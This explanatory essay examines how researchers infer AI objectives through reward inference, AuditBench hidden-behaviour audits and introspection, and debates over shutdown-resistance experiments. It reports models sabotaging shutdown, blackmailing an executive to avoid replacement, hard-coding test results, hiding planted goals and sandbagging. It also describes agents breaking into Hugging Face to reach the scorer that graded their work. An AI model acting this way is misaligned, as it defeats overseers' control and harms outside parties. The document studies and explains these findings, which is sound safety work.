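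In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested how firmly such motives hold. Their models assigned crews to trading voyages in an invented world. A model could pick the cheapest crew or follow a charter based on skill and whose turn it was, with no mention of price. They trained copies of GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on documents that described one motive or the other. They then trained each copy on 8,192 assignments in which both motives favoured the same crew. When the motives later conflicted, the copy trained on charter documents followed the charter 90 per cent of the time, and the copy trained on profit documents chose the cheapest crew 92 per cent of the time.

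The researchers then replaced 164 of the 8,192 assignments, or 2 per cent, with ones that favoured the opposite motive, and repeated the training. The charter copy now followed the charter only 13 per cent of the time, and the profit copy chose the cheapest crew 46 per cent of the time. As with the coins, a small share of the training data had a large effect on what the system pursued. An outsider who has seen nearly all of a model's training data may therefore not know which motive it learned.

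Baines and colleagues ran most conditions only once, and they expect that leading developers have better methods. But other results also suggest that what a model reads early on is a poor guide to its later motives. In a version with reinforcement learning, a different model often reasoned about the charter's ideas, sometimes quoting it word for word, and then chose the cheapest crew anyway. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that the effects of training on documents about misaligned AI tended to disappear after the model learned to reason.

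### Choosing tests that separate the hypotheses

An observation helps to decide between two hypotheses only if they predict different behaviour. Suppose an observer thinks a dispatcher is equally likely to follow the charter or seek profit. After a thousand assignments in which both motives favour the same crew, the odds are still 1 to 1. When the motives conflict, a dispatcher like the charter copy picks the charter's crew 90 per cent of the time, and one like the profit copy does so at most 8 per cent of the time. If the dispatcher picks the charter's crew in one such conflict, the odds that it follows the charter therefore rise to at least 11 to 1. After three independent choices of that kind, they rise to more than 1,400 to 1.

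The CoinRun tests worked in the same way:

| Test | If it seeks coins | If it moves right | If it heads for the wall | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin by the end wall | Reaches the end | Reaches the end | Reaches the end | Reached the end |
| Coin somewhere else | Goes to the coin | Runs past | Runs past | Usually ran past |
| Wall it can pass through | Goes to the coin | Goes through | Stops | Went through |

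*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses the term *distinguishing levels* for levels that separate the intended goal from a rival. In its two games about finding cheese, agents trained by every method did well on the other levels, even those that pursued the wrong goal on distinguishing levels. High scores on ordinary tests, however many, are therefore poor evidence that an agent has learned the right goal.

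Asking a model about its motives may not distinguish between the hypotheses either. In conversation, the charter copy that had seen the 164 conflicting examples knew and endorsed the charter about as much as the copy that had not. But the two copies chose crews very differently. As the charter's crew became more expensive, the copy that had seen the conflicting examples chose it less and less often, while the other copy's choices hardly changed. Varying the price can therefore show both whether a system has a motive and how much it will give up for it.

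Even a test designed to separate two goals can be inconclusive if the agent's beliefs are unknown. The CoinRun agent would have behaved the same way if it wanted coins but believed they were always further to the right. One way to tell a mistaken belief from a different goal is to correct the belief and see whether the behaviour changes. This was hardly possible with the CoinRun agent, because its network had no memory of earlier moments in a level. It is easier with a language model, because a tester can give it the missing fact or change its instructions, as researchers did when they studied whether models resist shutdown.

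Some hypotheses about a system's objective predict different behaviour only in cases that are hard to check. To find out whether the code-judging system reports the truth or the engineer's opinion, a tester needs bugs that the engineer would miss. The tester can plant some and so know the right answers, but this only covers bugs that a person can devise. For subtler bugs, the two kinds of system would give different answers, and nobody would know which was correct.

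## Recovering objectives from language models

To test a method for inferring objectives, researchers need systems for which they already know the answer. With language models, they can either train a model with a known reward and check whether the method recovers that reward from the model's replies, or plant a particular behaviour in a model and check whether an investigator finds it. In both cases, they know for certain only how they trained the model, and it may have learned to pursue something else.

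### Replies as actions

*The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) treats the prompt as the state and the model's whole reply as the action. The task ends after one reply, so there are no later rewards to discount. The demonstrations are pairs of replies to the same prompt, one from a model before a round of training and one from the model after it. The method assumes that the trained model prefers the reply produced after training.

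Treating every task as ending after one reply makes the problem much simpler, but the method then cannot represent later aims. If a model flattered a user today to gain influence over her next week, we could infer only that it values flattery. The pairs of replies show how two models differ, but they don't record real choices, because nobody offered the trained model both. If training made the replies shorter as well as politer, the inferred reward may be higher for short replies even if nobody rewarded shortness.

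The correct answer in these experiments is the reward that the researchers used in training. Bou and colleagues based theirs on a classifier that scores text for toxicity. They trained seven models, ranging from 70 million to 8 billion parameters, to continue prompts without writing anything toxic. On a set of high-risk prompts, between 12 and 26 per cent of the continuations were toxic before training. After training, most of the models produced toxic continuations 2 per cent of the time or less.

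### A distribution over rewards

Because many rewards fit the same behaviour, a method that returns only one of them hides how uncertain the answer is. The Alignment Auditor returns a distribution over rewards, in four steps:

1. Turn each reply into a list of features by averaging the numbers that represent the text inside the model.
2. Assume that the reward is a weighted sum of these features, with unknown weights.
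3. Assume that the trained model chooses its own reply over the earlier one as a noisily rational agent would, with a fixed sensitivity.
4. Start from the assumption that each weight is probably near zero, then revise the probabilities with Bayes' rule as the pairs arrive in five batches.

The result is a range of plausible values for each weight. If a feature never differed between the two replies in any pair, the range for its weight would stay as wide as it started, and the auditor would know that the data had not determined that weight.

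The method treats the weights as independent to make the calculation manageable, but this can hide this kind of ambiguity. Suppose that swearing and exclamation marks always occur together. The pairs then determine only the sum of the two weights, so the model could be averse only to swearing or only to exclamation marks. The independence assumption leaves out this trade-off and makes the estimated range for each weight too narrow.

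The inferred reward scored the trained model's reply higher in 75 per cent of pairs for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and in 77 per cent for one with 8 billion, where guessing would give 50. When the researchers replaced toxicity with helpfulness, the figures were 72.5 and 72.9 per cent. Processing the data in five batches instead of one made the distribution over rewards far narrower but did not improve accuracy on pairs, which was 75 per cent with five batches and 76 with one. A narrow distribution means that few rewards of the assumed form remain plausible, but the true reward may not have that form.

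Bou and colleagues also ran a harder test, retraining the original model with the inferred reward in place of the classifier. With the reward from the first batch, the model learned to write fragments such as "Edit. And", which are not toxic but make no sense. With the rewards from later batches, it wrote fluent replies on the right topic, and toxicity fell about as much as it had with the real classifier. This test gives better evidence than accuracy on pairs, because training pushes a model towards replies unlike any in the original data, and a faulty reward is more likely to fail on such replies.

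An auditor can also use the distribution to judge when not to trust the inferred reward. The researchers inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts, then tried to identify the affected replies by how widely the plausible rewards varied for each reply. The rewards varied more for an affected reply than for an unaffected one in about 87 per cent of comparisons. The toxicity classifier's scores were barely better than chance at the same task.

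#### Whether the model pursues the reward

The evidence from Bou and colleagues supports the claim that their method recovers roughly what the training rewarded, which is narrower than their conclusion that it recovers the model's true objective. Suppose someone had used the same method on the CoinRun agent, comparing its runs on the training levels with those of an untrained agent. The trained agent reached the coin far more often, so the inferred reward could have matched the coin reward almost perfectly, even though the agent would have run past the coin if someone had moved it.

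A detoxified model might have learned to seek a good score from the classifier, to avoid upsetting people, or simply to stop using certain words. All three kinds of model could produce the same pairs. Testing them with insults that contain no rude words would help to tell them apart. A model that tries to avoid upsetting people would have a reason to avoid such insults, but one that seeks a good score would not if the classifier missed them.

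### Concentrating on the difficult pairs

Most pairs reveal little, since almost any sensible reward gives a higher score to a civil reply than to a string of insults. *Learning from Failures* (Patel, Bou and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on the pairs that the current inferred reward ranks wrongly or scores almost equally. Its method, *failure-aware inverse reinforcement learning*, learns a correction from these difficult pairs alone and adds it to the reward. In one version, the two replies in a difficult pair must also differ in reward by a larger margin than in other pairs. The method corrects clear errors first, then subtler ones.

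The researchers collected 20,000 pairs from each of several small models that they had trained with a toxicity classifier. They tried two ways of finding the difficult pairs: using the inferred reward's own scores, or also checking those scores against correct toxicity labels. These are the results for the more successful of their two basic methods, tested on a model with 410 million parameters:

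| Method | Chance of scoring a trained reply above an earlier one | Distance from the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.885 | 0.709 |
| Failure-aware, with correct labels | 0.909 | 0.628 |
| Failure-aware, without labels | 0.922 | 0.822 |

The last column compares the two sets of scores after removing differences in scale and any added constant, so 0 would be a perfect match. In Patel and colleagues' figures, the version without labels ended up further from the true reward than the standard method did, although they write that it came closest. Only the version with labels came closer than the standard method, and someone investigating an unknown objective would not have such labels.

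One possible explanation is that some near-ties are real. If the true reward scores two civil replies almost equally, forcing their scores apart moves the inferred reward away from the truth, even if this makes it easier to identify which model wrote which reply. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that their method can mistake a real near-tie for an error. They also prove that the extra requirements reduce the set of possible rewards, but this would happen even if a requirement were false.

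The inferred rewards were still useful for training. When the researchers retrained a model with a failure-aware reward, it gave toxic replies about 6 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for a standard inferred reward and 4 per cent for the real one. This is enough to make another model polite, but it doesn't show that the first model pursued politeness, because the researchers again checked the inferred rewards against the training objective.

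### Describing the reward in plain language

Both of these methods describe a reward by numerical features that mean little to a person. Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026), in *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, instead describe it with a short weighted list of objectives in English. Their method, Obj-Disco, needs the reward's scores and *checkpoints*, copies of the model saved at intervals during training. It builds up the list like this:

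1. Find prompts for which the current list explains the reward's scores worst.
2. Show a language model how the replies to those prompts changed from one checkpoint to the next, and ask it to describe the main trend.
3. Choose the description that most reduces the unexplained part of the scores.
4. Discard it if other language models, working from the description alone, score replies too differently, or if the trained model's performance on it does not follow a predictable trend.
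5. Repeat until the list holds as many objectives as the user asked for.

For one reward model meant to promote helpfulness, the list gave a weight of 0.35 to specific and clear practical advice, 0.27 to longer replies, and 0.08 to being more permissive about illegal or unethical acts.

The researchers tested Obj-Disco on rewards they had made by combining three known objectives, and on publicly available reward models. In each case they trained a new model on the objectives Obj-Disco found. In every setting, the new model earned over 90 per cent as much of the true reward as the original model did.

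That figure may overstate how well the method works, because it does not subtract the model's score before training. Suppose a model scores 6 before training, 10 after training on the true reward, and 9 after training on the discovered list instead. The fit is 90 per cent, but the list has reproduced only three quarters of the improvement.

The results were also less impressive when people judged similarity. Participants saw a reply from the original trained model and chose the most similar of four others. They picked the Obj-Disco model's reply 35.6 per cent of the time, compared with 27.1 per cent for a model trained on a list that a language model had proposed in one go, and 20.6 per cent for the untrained model.

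The method's most useful result was unplanned. It found a misaligned objective in 58.8 per cent of 34 trials with the helpfulness reward, compared with 44.1 per cent for a version limited to 15 objectives chosen in advance. Another language model decided which objectives counted as misaligned, so these rates depend on its judgement. Bou and colleagues had used the same reward model as the correct answer in their helpfulness test, so a method that recovered it perfectly would also have recovered any unintended incentives in it.

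Obj-Disco can therefore show developers that they are rewarding something they did not intend, which is an outer alignment problem. It is much less useful for finding out what objective the model learned. It lists only objectives that help explain the reward's scores, so it would miss any aim unrelated to them. An outsider who has only the finished model cannot use the method.

### Looking for behaviour that somebody planted

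Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built *AuditBench*, a set of models with known hidden behaviours for investigators to find. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, to play a fictional assistant with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some sound like aims, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or making users emotionally attached. Others sound more like habits, such as becoming more cheerful as a conversation goes on. The researchers planted each behaviour using either example conversations or documents describing it, then used one of two kinds of further training to stop the model admitting it. This produced 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

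The investigator was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, working as an agent. It questioned each model and then made ten guesses, succeeding if any matched the planted behaviour. With ordinary conversation alone, it succeeded in 35.5 per cent of attempts. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0 per cent by generating many varied texts for the model to continue outside the usual chat format. Tools that read or altered the model's internal activity helped with some models, but did worse overall than the best tools that did neither.

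The investigator's success depended greatly on how the researchers had trained the model. Its average success rate across all the tools was 51.3 per cent on the easiest group of models and 22.2 per cent on the hardest. On the hardest group, no tool improved on conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues do not know which group most resembles future systems, so these figures do not measure how likely an audit of a real system is to succeed.

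Sometimes the investigator had the evidence but misread it. Such evidence is much easier to use for testing a hypothesis than for forming one. When studying the model that grew more cheerful, the investigator saw summaries describing the rising enthusiasm, but concluded that the model was telling users what they wanted to hear. Another model hard-coded expected test results into programs. A tool that read the model's internal activity pointed to the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

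The success rates also overstate how well a real auditor would do, because a real auditor would have to decide which of the ten guesses was right and would not know beforehand that there was anything to find.

#### Whether planted behaviour resembles a learned objective

Planted behaviour may be unusually easy to detect. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that they trained each behaviour directly into the model, and that such narrow training tends to change a small, readable part of a network. An objective that developed over all of training might be spread much more widely through the network.

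Concealment may differ too. Researchers trained the AuditBench models to hide their objectives when asked a particular range of questions. A model that hid an objective for its own reasons could notice that it was being audited and change its behaviour, which would make it harder to catch. But a model that acquired an objective by accident might have no reason or training to hide it, and could be easier to catch than the AuditBench models.

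An investigator can also find the planted behaviour without learning whether it reflects an objective. A model that favours Russia in policy discussions may only have learned to phrase its answers in a certain way. Or it may want to advance Russia's interests, in which case it might pass on secrets if given access to them. An investigator who correctly reports "favours Russia in policy discussions" meets the benchmark's standard, but would need further tests to tell which of these is true.

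Some other planted behaviours are closer to objectives, and attempts to find them have had mixed results. Sheshadri and colleagues describe an exercise in which three of four human teams found a hidden reward-hacking objective. In another exercise, access to models' outputs alone was not enough to identify those that deliberately did badly on tests of their abilities.

### Asking the model

A much easier way to learn a model's objective would be to ask the model. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) sets out conditions for counting an answer as a report of an internal state, including that the answer must be accurate and that changing the state would change the answer.

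A model can describe its internal state accurately without drawing on that state. Before they were trained not to confess, many AuditBench models admitted their behaviour when asked, which Sheshadri and colleagues take as a sign that the models were aware of it. But the models that confessed most readily had learned the behaviour from documents describing it, so they may only have been repeating what they had read.

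Some evidence suggests that models have information about themselves that an observer lacks. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment in which researchers trained one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and trained a second model on records of the first one's behaviour. The first model predicted its own behaviour better than the second did. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) lists studies in which models that had learned a rule or policy from examples could sometimes put it into words.

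Other results are less favourable. The survey also reports that a model's judgements of whether sentences were grammatical matched its own internal probabilities no better than other models' judgements did. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) re-examined a test in which models predict labels derived from their own internal activity. Simple classifiers given only the input did as well as the models or better, so a model can pass that test without any special access to its own workings.

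A more direct test is to change a model's internal state and see whether its answer changes. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers inserted the internal pattern for a known concept into a model's activity and asked the model about its state. They found limited self-awareness, but it is unclear how far this carries over to ordinary conditions. A newly inserted concept is also very different from a long-standing goal.

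A model's failure to report an internal state or influence is weak evidence that none exists. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes an inserted "pain" state that changed a model's behaviour and that the model could learn to name without error. Yet when asked about the state, the model gave almost no more reports of it than in matched controls, and the only excess was 2.2 percentage points. According to the survey, models also used hints about the right answer that researchers had planted in prompts, but acknowledged them in only a minority of their written reasoning.

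Confessions can be false as well. One AuditBench tool altered models' internal activity to make them more honest, and they often admitted to faults they did not have. The investigator followed these false leads, and its success rate fell from 35.5 to 22.3 per cent. Instructions can also produce false confessions. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) found in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* that a model with no planted goal often invented a generic one, such as keeping users engaged, when told that it had a special goal and must not deny it.

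How much a confession counts as evidence depends on how often models without the goal make the same one. Suppose 60 per cent of models with a certain goal admit to it under neutral questioning, and 20 per cent of models without it also do. A confession then triples the odds that the model has the goal, and a denial halves them. If the instructions insist that there is a goal, nearly every model will name one, so naming one is almost no evidence of having it. An unusual and specific goal that a model repeatedly reports under neutral questioning is much better evidence, because a model without that goal is unlikely to keep inventing it.

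Even a consistent answer needs checking against behaviour, because a model can endorse a motive in conversation but seldom act on it, as in the experiment with trading voyages. A confession is most useful as a source of hypotheses, which the AuditBench investigator often lacked. If a model says that it favours one country, an auditor can test this by giving it decisions in which helping that country has a downside.

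## The dispute over why models resisted shutdown

In 2025, Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, gave language models a series of simple maths problems. Partway through, a notice warned them that asking for the next problem would shut down the computer. Some models interfered with the shutdown mechanism and carried on. Many people saw this as an instinct for survival, but at least three other motives would produce the same behaviour.

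*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all resisted shutdown in some trials, and the rates varied widely between models and wordings. According to News Ghana's *Advanced AI Systems Display Self Preservation Tendencies*, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 early tests. Grok 4 did so in 92.6 per cent of trials at first, and in 72 per cent when the instructions explicitly told it to allow the shutdown.

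Moving that instruction to the *system prompt*, the instructions a developer gives a model before any user's message, raised Grok 4's resistance rate to 97 per cent. Schlatter and colleagues found that models consistently obeyed the instruction less often when it was there, which was surprising because developers generally intend the system prompt to carry more authority. Resistance was also more common when the models read that they would "never run again", according to TRT World's *Advanced AI models show “survival-like” behaviours, researchers warn*.

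### Four explanations and what they predict

A model might resist because it wants to survive, or because it wants to finish the maths problems. It might have no settled preference and be unsure which of two conflicting instructions comes first. Or it might take the whole scene for a puzzle in which getting past the shutdown is the real challenge. These explanations predict different results if a researcher changes the experiment:

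| Explanation | Shutdown comes after the task is finished | Instructions clearly put shutdown first | Shutdown is permanent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to survive | Resists | Resists, unless it cares more about obeying | Resists more |
| Wants to finish the task | Complies | Resists, unless it cares more about obeying | Resists more, if it could otherwise finish later |
| Unsure which instruction comes first | Complies | Complies | No change |
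| Thinks it is a puzzle | Complies, if the puzzle seems to be over | Complies, if this convinces it that the shutdown is not part of the puzzle | Little change |

The "never run again" result is weaker evidence of a wish to survive than it seems, because a model whose only goal is to finish its task also has more reason to resist a permanent shutdown than a temporary one. Moving the shutdown to the end of the task is a better way to tell the two motives apart.

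### The Google DeepMind test

A team at Google DeepMind built its own version of the experiment in 2025 and ran it mainly on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model had to collect problems one at a time and submit all its answers at the end. The third problem came with a notice that the next request would shut the machine down, so a model that complied would never submit its answers. The team counted a run as compliant only if the model asked for the next problem straight away. This was stricter than Palisade's standard, which counted only successful sabotage as resistance.

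The team ran each version 1,000 times:

| Instructions to Gemini 2.5 Pro | Complied |
|---|---|
| No mention of shutdown in advance | 7% |
| A shutdown notice may appear, and the model must allow it | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown takes precedence over everything else | 100% |
| The same, but the model will also be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| No clarification, but shutdown comes only after the answers are in | 100% |

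With no failures in 1,000 runs, the true failure rate is unlikely to be above about 0.3 per cent. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs of each of the last three versions.

The team chose what to change by reading the model's *reasoning traces*, the text it writes while working out what to do. When Gemini had read the advance warning and still failed to comply, its trace always mentioned completing the main task or at least saving its progress. Many traces also included speculation that the shutdown notice might be part of a puzzle or challenge. The team used a language model to sort the traces, and people checked a sample. This speculation appeared in 33 per cent of Gemini's failures without the advance warning and 89 per cent of its failures with it.

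Together with the compliance rates, these figures suggest two causes. The warning cut failures in which Gemini did not mention a puzzle from about 62 per cent of all runs to 2 per cent. Failures in which it did mention one fell only from about 31 per cent to 14 per cent. The warning therefore seems to have resolved most of the uncertainty about priorities, but to have been less effective when the model treated the situation as a possible trick. One member of the team compared the model to someone in an escape room who hears that picking up the key will end the game early. Many players would assume the announcement was part of the game.

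A trace may leave out what drove a decision, as happened when models used planted hints without acknowledging them. The DeepMind team's argument is stronger because the team also changed what the traces pointed to, and the behaviour changed too. But the instruction that brought compliance to 100 per cent both set the priority and included a direction to keep requesting problems. The team added that direction because Gemini had sometimes stopped acting altogether, apparently believing that this was how to accept a shutdown, so some of the earlier "resistance" was a misunderstanding.

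The results count heavily against a strong drive to survive in these three models. They cannot exclude a weak one, because a model with a slight preference to keep running and a much stronger preference for following instructions would also have complied every time. The DeepMind team accepts this, and concludes that its version of the experiment is too sensitive to wording to measure a weak preference.

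### Why clear instructions did not always work

Palisade had also tried clearer instructions, which reduced resistance but did not eliminate it. When the DeepMind team tested Palisade's wordings in its own environment, they worked less well than DeepMind's wordings, so part of the difference came from the exact phrasing. The choice of models probably matters too, because the three models DeepMind tested did not include Grok 4, which had the highest rates reported above. Digi24's *De ce refuză unele modele de inteligență artificială să fie oprite?* reports that the psychologist Peter J. Marshall considers it an open question why some resistance persisted.

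The two teams disagree less than the headlines suggested. One Palisade researcher has said that both teams attribute much of the resistance to something like a drive to complete tasks, and that Palisade never claimed the models had a general motive to survive. The researcher added that an instruction to put shutdown above all other instructions had not eliminated resistance in every model Palisade tested, but did not consider this the main issue. Researchers can find a prompt that removes almost any particular behaviour, so finding one reveals little about how the model will behave under other prompts.

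A drive to finish tasks and unclear priorities are compatible explanations. Conflicting instructions can pull a model in two directions only if it gives some weight to each. Clarifying the priority may settle the conflict without weakening the drive, which could then show up again wherever nobody had thought to set a priority.

A separate experiment by Anthropic is harder to explain by unfinished tasks. Models working for a fictional company learned that they were about to be replaced and found material they could use to blackmail the executive responsible. Most still resorted to blackmail when they had no explicit goal and had read that the replacement would share their goals. In some reasoning traces, models called self-preservation critical, while in others they expressed distrust of the executive or of the claim about the replacement. Anthropic suspected a combination of a desire for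 self-preservation, faulty reasoning about the company's interests and suspicion of the set-up.

### Requests to stop during ordinary work

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven newer models by inserting requests to stop into recordings of programming work, taken from two standard benchmarks and from real developers' sessions. The models could check a digital signature to see whether a request was genuine. Across 63,000 tests, they failed to comply 0.8 per cent of the time on one benchmark, 3.6 per cent on the other and 1.4 per cent in the developers' sessions. The highest rate was 11.7 per cent, for Qwen 3.8 27B on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 did not exceed 0.3 per cent in any of the three settings.

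In a smaller set of runs without the signature check, Qwen's resistance rate on Terminal-Bench 2 was 47.5 per cent, and Fable 5's was 23 per cent instead of zero. This suggests that models also resist because they doubt that the person asking has the authority to stop them. The researchers also planted fake shutdown requests in files that the models read while working. Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of 32 fake requests and Qwen obeyed none. A model that refuses to stop may therefore be guarding against impostors, while always stopping when asked may just show that a model is easy to fool.

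Doubt about authority does not explain every refusal. In the developers' sessions, 60.8 per cent of failures came after the model had checked the signature and learned that the request was genuine. Biyani and colleagues had another model label the reasons given in these sessions. The tested model put the task first in 25.8 per cent of the labelled failures and called the request suspicious in 20.7 per cent. In another 18.5 per cent, it agreed to stop but selected the option to postpone. On the benchmark with the lowest failure rate, about half of the failures had no stated reason. The researchers warn that these labels do not establish the models' underlying motives.

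How resistance rates varied with the wording is more informative than what the models said. Of the six requests, a notice that the task had been cancelled met the least resistance in all three settings. A model that wants to finish its work has little reason to continue work that nobody will use. But the notice did not mention shutdown, so a model that wanted to survive would also have had less reason to resist. A warning that the model had nearly used up its budget and must stop sometimes had the opposite effect. Kimi K3 responded that it needed to apply its fix quickly before the budget ran out.

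### Whether it matters where the motive comes from

Neel Nanda, a member of the DeepMind team, and Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where the team posted its results, disagreed about how reassuring it would be if the models had resisted only to finish a task they had been given.

Nanda distinguishes two cases. In the narrow one, a model resists being switched off because it notices that this would prevent it from finishing its assigned task. In the general one, training has given the model a lasting preference for staying on, which it brings to every task. He thinks the narrow case fully explains the experiment, so the experiment is no longer evidence for the general one. The distinction matters to him because a user who controls a model's goals can also add limits, such as an instruction that allowing shutdown always comes first. He compares the narrow case to a powerful and dangerous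 tool and the general case to a dangerous agent in its own right.

Habryka thinks the narrow case is already most of the problem. Staying on helps with almost any task, so a model that works this out anew in each conversation will resist shutdown under a wide range of goals, even if none of those goals lasts into the next one. He expects this reasoning to get stronger as developers train models on longer tasks. Instructions can block particular results of the reasoning, but there are too many possible results to list. An instruction to allow shutdown, for example, would not stop a model from reporting its user to the government.

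Their disagreement is therefore mainly about whether instructions can limit a capable model in unforeseen situations. The experiment offers only a little evidence on this. Another participant predicted that a general instruction to obey the user's intent would not have stopped the resistance. Nanda agreed, but argued that this was because the model could not tell what the user intended in such a strange situation. He expects more capable models to understand such instructions better, whereas Habryka expects them to find more reasons to act against what people want.

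A more direct test would replace the maths problems with a goal the model acquired in training, so that no instruction in the prompt competed with the shutdown. One member of the DeepMind team said they would expect more resistance in that case. Biyani and colleagues also note that they tested only goals given in the prompt, and that models with misaligned goals from training might resist more.

### The comparison with ape-language research

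In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute compare research on AI *scheming*, the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee, Washoe, learned 132 signs and was famous for signing "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Many researchers thought they would soon be able to converse with apes. The psychologist Herb Terrace then recorded and counted the signs of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting him, and funding for the field then collapsed. Summerfield and colleagues include the early shutdown results among their examples and make four criticisms.

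One criticism is that the evidence relies on anecdotes. In research on ape language, nobody had worked out how often an ape would produce something as apt as "water bird" by chance. In a widely repeated story about GPT-4, the model hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit and lied to him, but a researcher had suggested the website and done the browsing. One reply is that a single case is enough to show that a danger exists. Summerfield and colleagues answer that a tennis player who wrongly calls one ball out may be cheating or mistaken, and only a pattern can show which. Palisade later ran more than 100,000 trials, which largely meets this criticism. The number of trials does not show how many set-ups the researchers tried before finding one that worked, but one of the Palisade team says it was about the second.

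**Missing hypotheses and controls.** The longest "sentence" by the chimpanzee Nim was 16 signs begging for an orange, as you would expect if he had learned to keep signing until food arrived. The researchers should have tested that simpler explanation. The equivalent explanation for shutdown resistance is that a model given two conflicting instructions sometimes follows the wrong one. The DeepMind team tested this by removing the conflict. Some researchers might object that models change every few months, so a study that waits for every control may come out too late to be useful. Summerfield and colleagues accept the trade-off but think the field has given too much weight to speed.

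A model told both to complete its task and to shut down will waver, and Summerfield and colleagues argue that this sounds menacing only because of the story built around it. A model told to recommend one dessert and also that another was better might waver too, and nobody would be alarmed. This is a sound argument about motive, since there is no need to suppose a special fear of shutdown if models waver at similar rates in both cases. It is less convincing about risk, because a model that prevents its own shutdown has removed a means of correcting it, while one that recommends the wrong dessert can still be corrected.

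**Exaggerated interpretation.** Summerfield and colleagues object to describing models as "pretending" or "willing" without evidence of the mental states those words imply. They compare a model to an actor, whose performance as a gangster is little evidence of what he wants or how he will behave at home. News coverage of the shutdown tests supports their complaint. TRT World presented the results as a possible "survival drive", a claim the Palisade researcher says the team never made. The comparison has limits, though, because a model connected to real computers can do real damage while playing a part. It also fits poorly with the refusals in recorded developers' sessions, where the model was given an ordinary programming job rather than a villain's role.

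Some researchers reply that the reasoning traces make the models' intentions obvious. Summerfield and colleagues call the traces suggestive but doubt that they capture the whole process behind a decision. The same doubt applies to traces that support a harmless explanation, so the DeepMind team's follow-up experiments are better evidence than its reading of Gemini's reasoning.

### Judging motives after the Hugging Face attack

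In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents seemed to be looking mainly for information about the program that scored their work, rather than for the answers. METR, which evaluates AI systems, based this partly on the reasoning traces of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, and 89 showed an interest in solutions or in records of other agents' attempts. About 60 per cent were mainly trying to understand or reach the scorer, and about 30 per cent were mainly trying to find solutions or records.

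The agents' situation also supports this conclusion. Many were already confident that their tasks could not be solved in the intended way. They had worked out how to produce the secret text that served as proof of success, but wrongly believed the scorer would check how they got it. The answer alone would therefore have been of little use to them, while details of the scorer might have helped them pass off a fake solution.

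The percentages are much less certain than the general conclusion. AI agents did the sorting, and METR did not have time to check their classifications closely. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack, and they often adopted the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. The two main motives also overlap, since an agent might want records of earlier attempts to learn how the scorer had judged them. Many agents in the attack had no clear idea how it would help and hoped to find something useful.

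METR had no access to the internal model behind about 95 per cent of the agents, because OpenAI had withdrawn it after the incident. METR therefore could not change one part of the situation and see whether the behaviour changed, as the DeepMind team had done with Gemini. For example, it could not tell the agents that the scorer would accept the secret text however they had obtained it, then check whether they still attacked Hugging Face.

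## How simple objectives produce complicated conduct

The agents that attacked Hugging Face went to great lengths, yet METR's account of what they were mainly looking for fits in one sentence. Elaborate behaviour does not need an elaborate motive. Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist who helped to found AI research, argued this in *The Psychology of Thinking* with the example of an ant walking home across a beach. The ant turns to climb a small dune at an easier angle and goes round a pebble. The bends in its path come from these obstacles, though someone who saw only a drawing of the path might take it for a skier's track on a rocky slope. The ant has a rough sense of where home is and deals with each obstacle when it gets there. Another small creature with the same home might take much the same route.

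Simon offered this as a hypothesis, which someone could test by building a machine about the size of an ant, giving it a few rules such as "go round anything you can't climb", and comparing its path with an ant's. He suggested only that an ant's cells and molecules may make little difference to where it walks, not that ants are simple inside.

He then said the same of people, but he considered only their thinking and counted their memory as part of the environment. Counting memory this way greatly weakens the claim, because a chess master is bound to look simple once everything they remember about past games is treated as part of the environment.

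Valentino Braitenberg, a neuroscientist, imagined even simpler creatures in a book of 1984. One group of his vehicles has two light sensors at the front and two motors at the back, one on each side, with a wire from each sensor to a motor. Only the wiring differs:

| Each sensor's wire goes to | Light makes the motor | With a lamp on the left, the vehicle | It looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| The motor on the same side | Speed up | Turns right, then slows down in the dark | Fear |
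| The motor on the other side | Speed up | Turns left and hits the lamp at speed | Aggression |
| The motor on the same side | Slow down | Turns left and stops, facing the lamp | Love |
| The motor on the other side | Slow down | Lingers, then turns right and moves off | Curiosity |

In the first row, the lamp shines more strongly on the left sensor, so the left wheel spins faster and the vehicle turns right. Nothing in the vehicle represents lamps or danger. According to UC Merced's *Little Vehicles Drive Big Ideas About Intelligent Behavior*, a later book took 250 pages to work out the patterns of movement such vehicles can produce.

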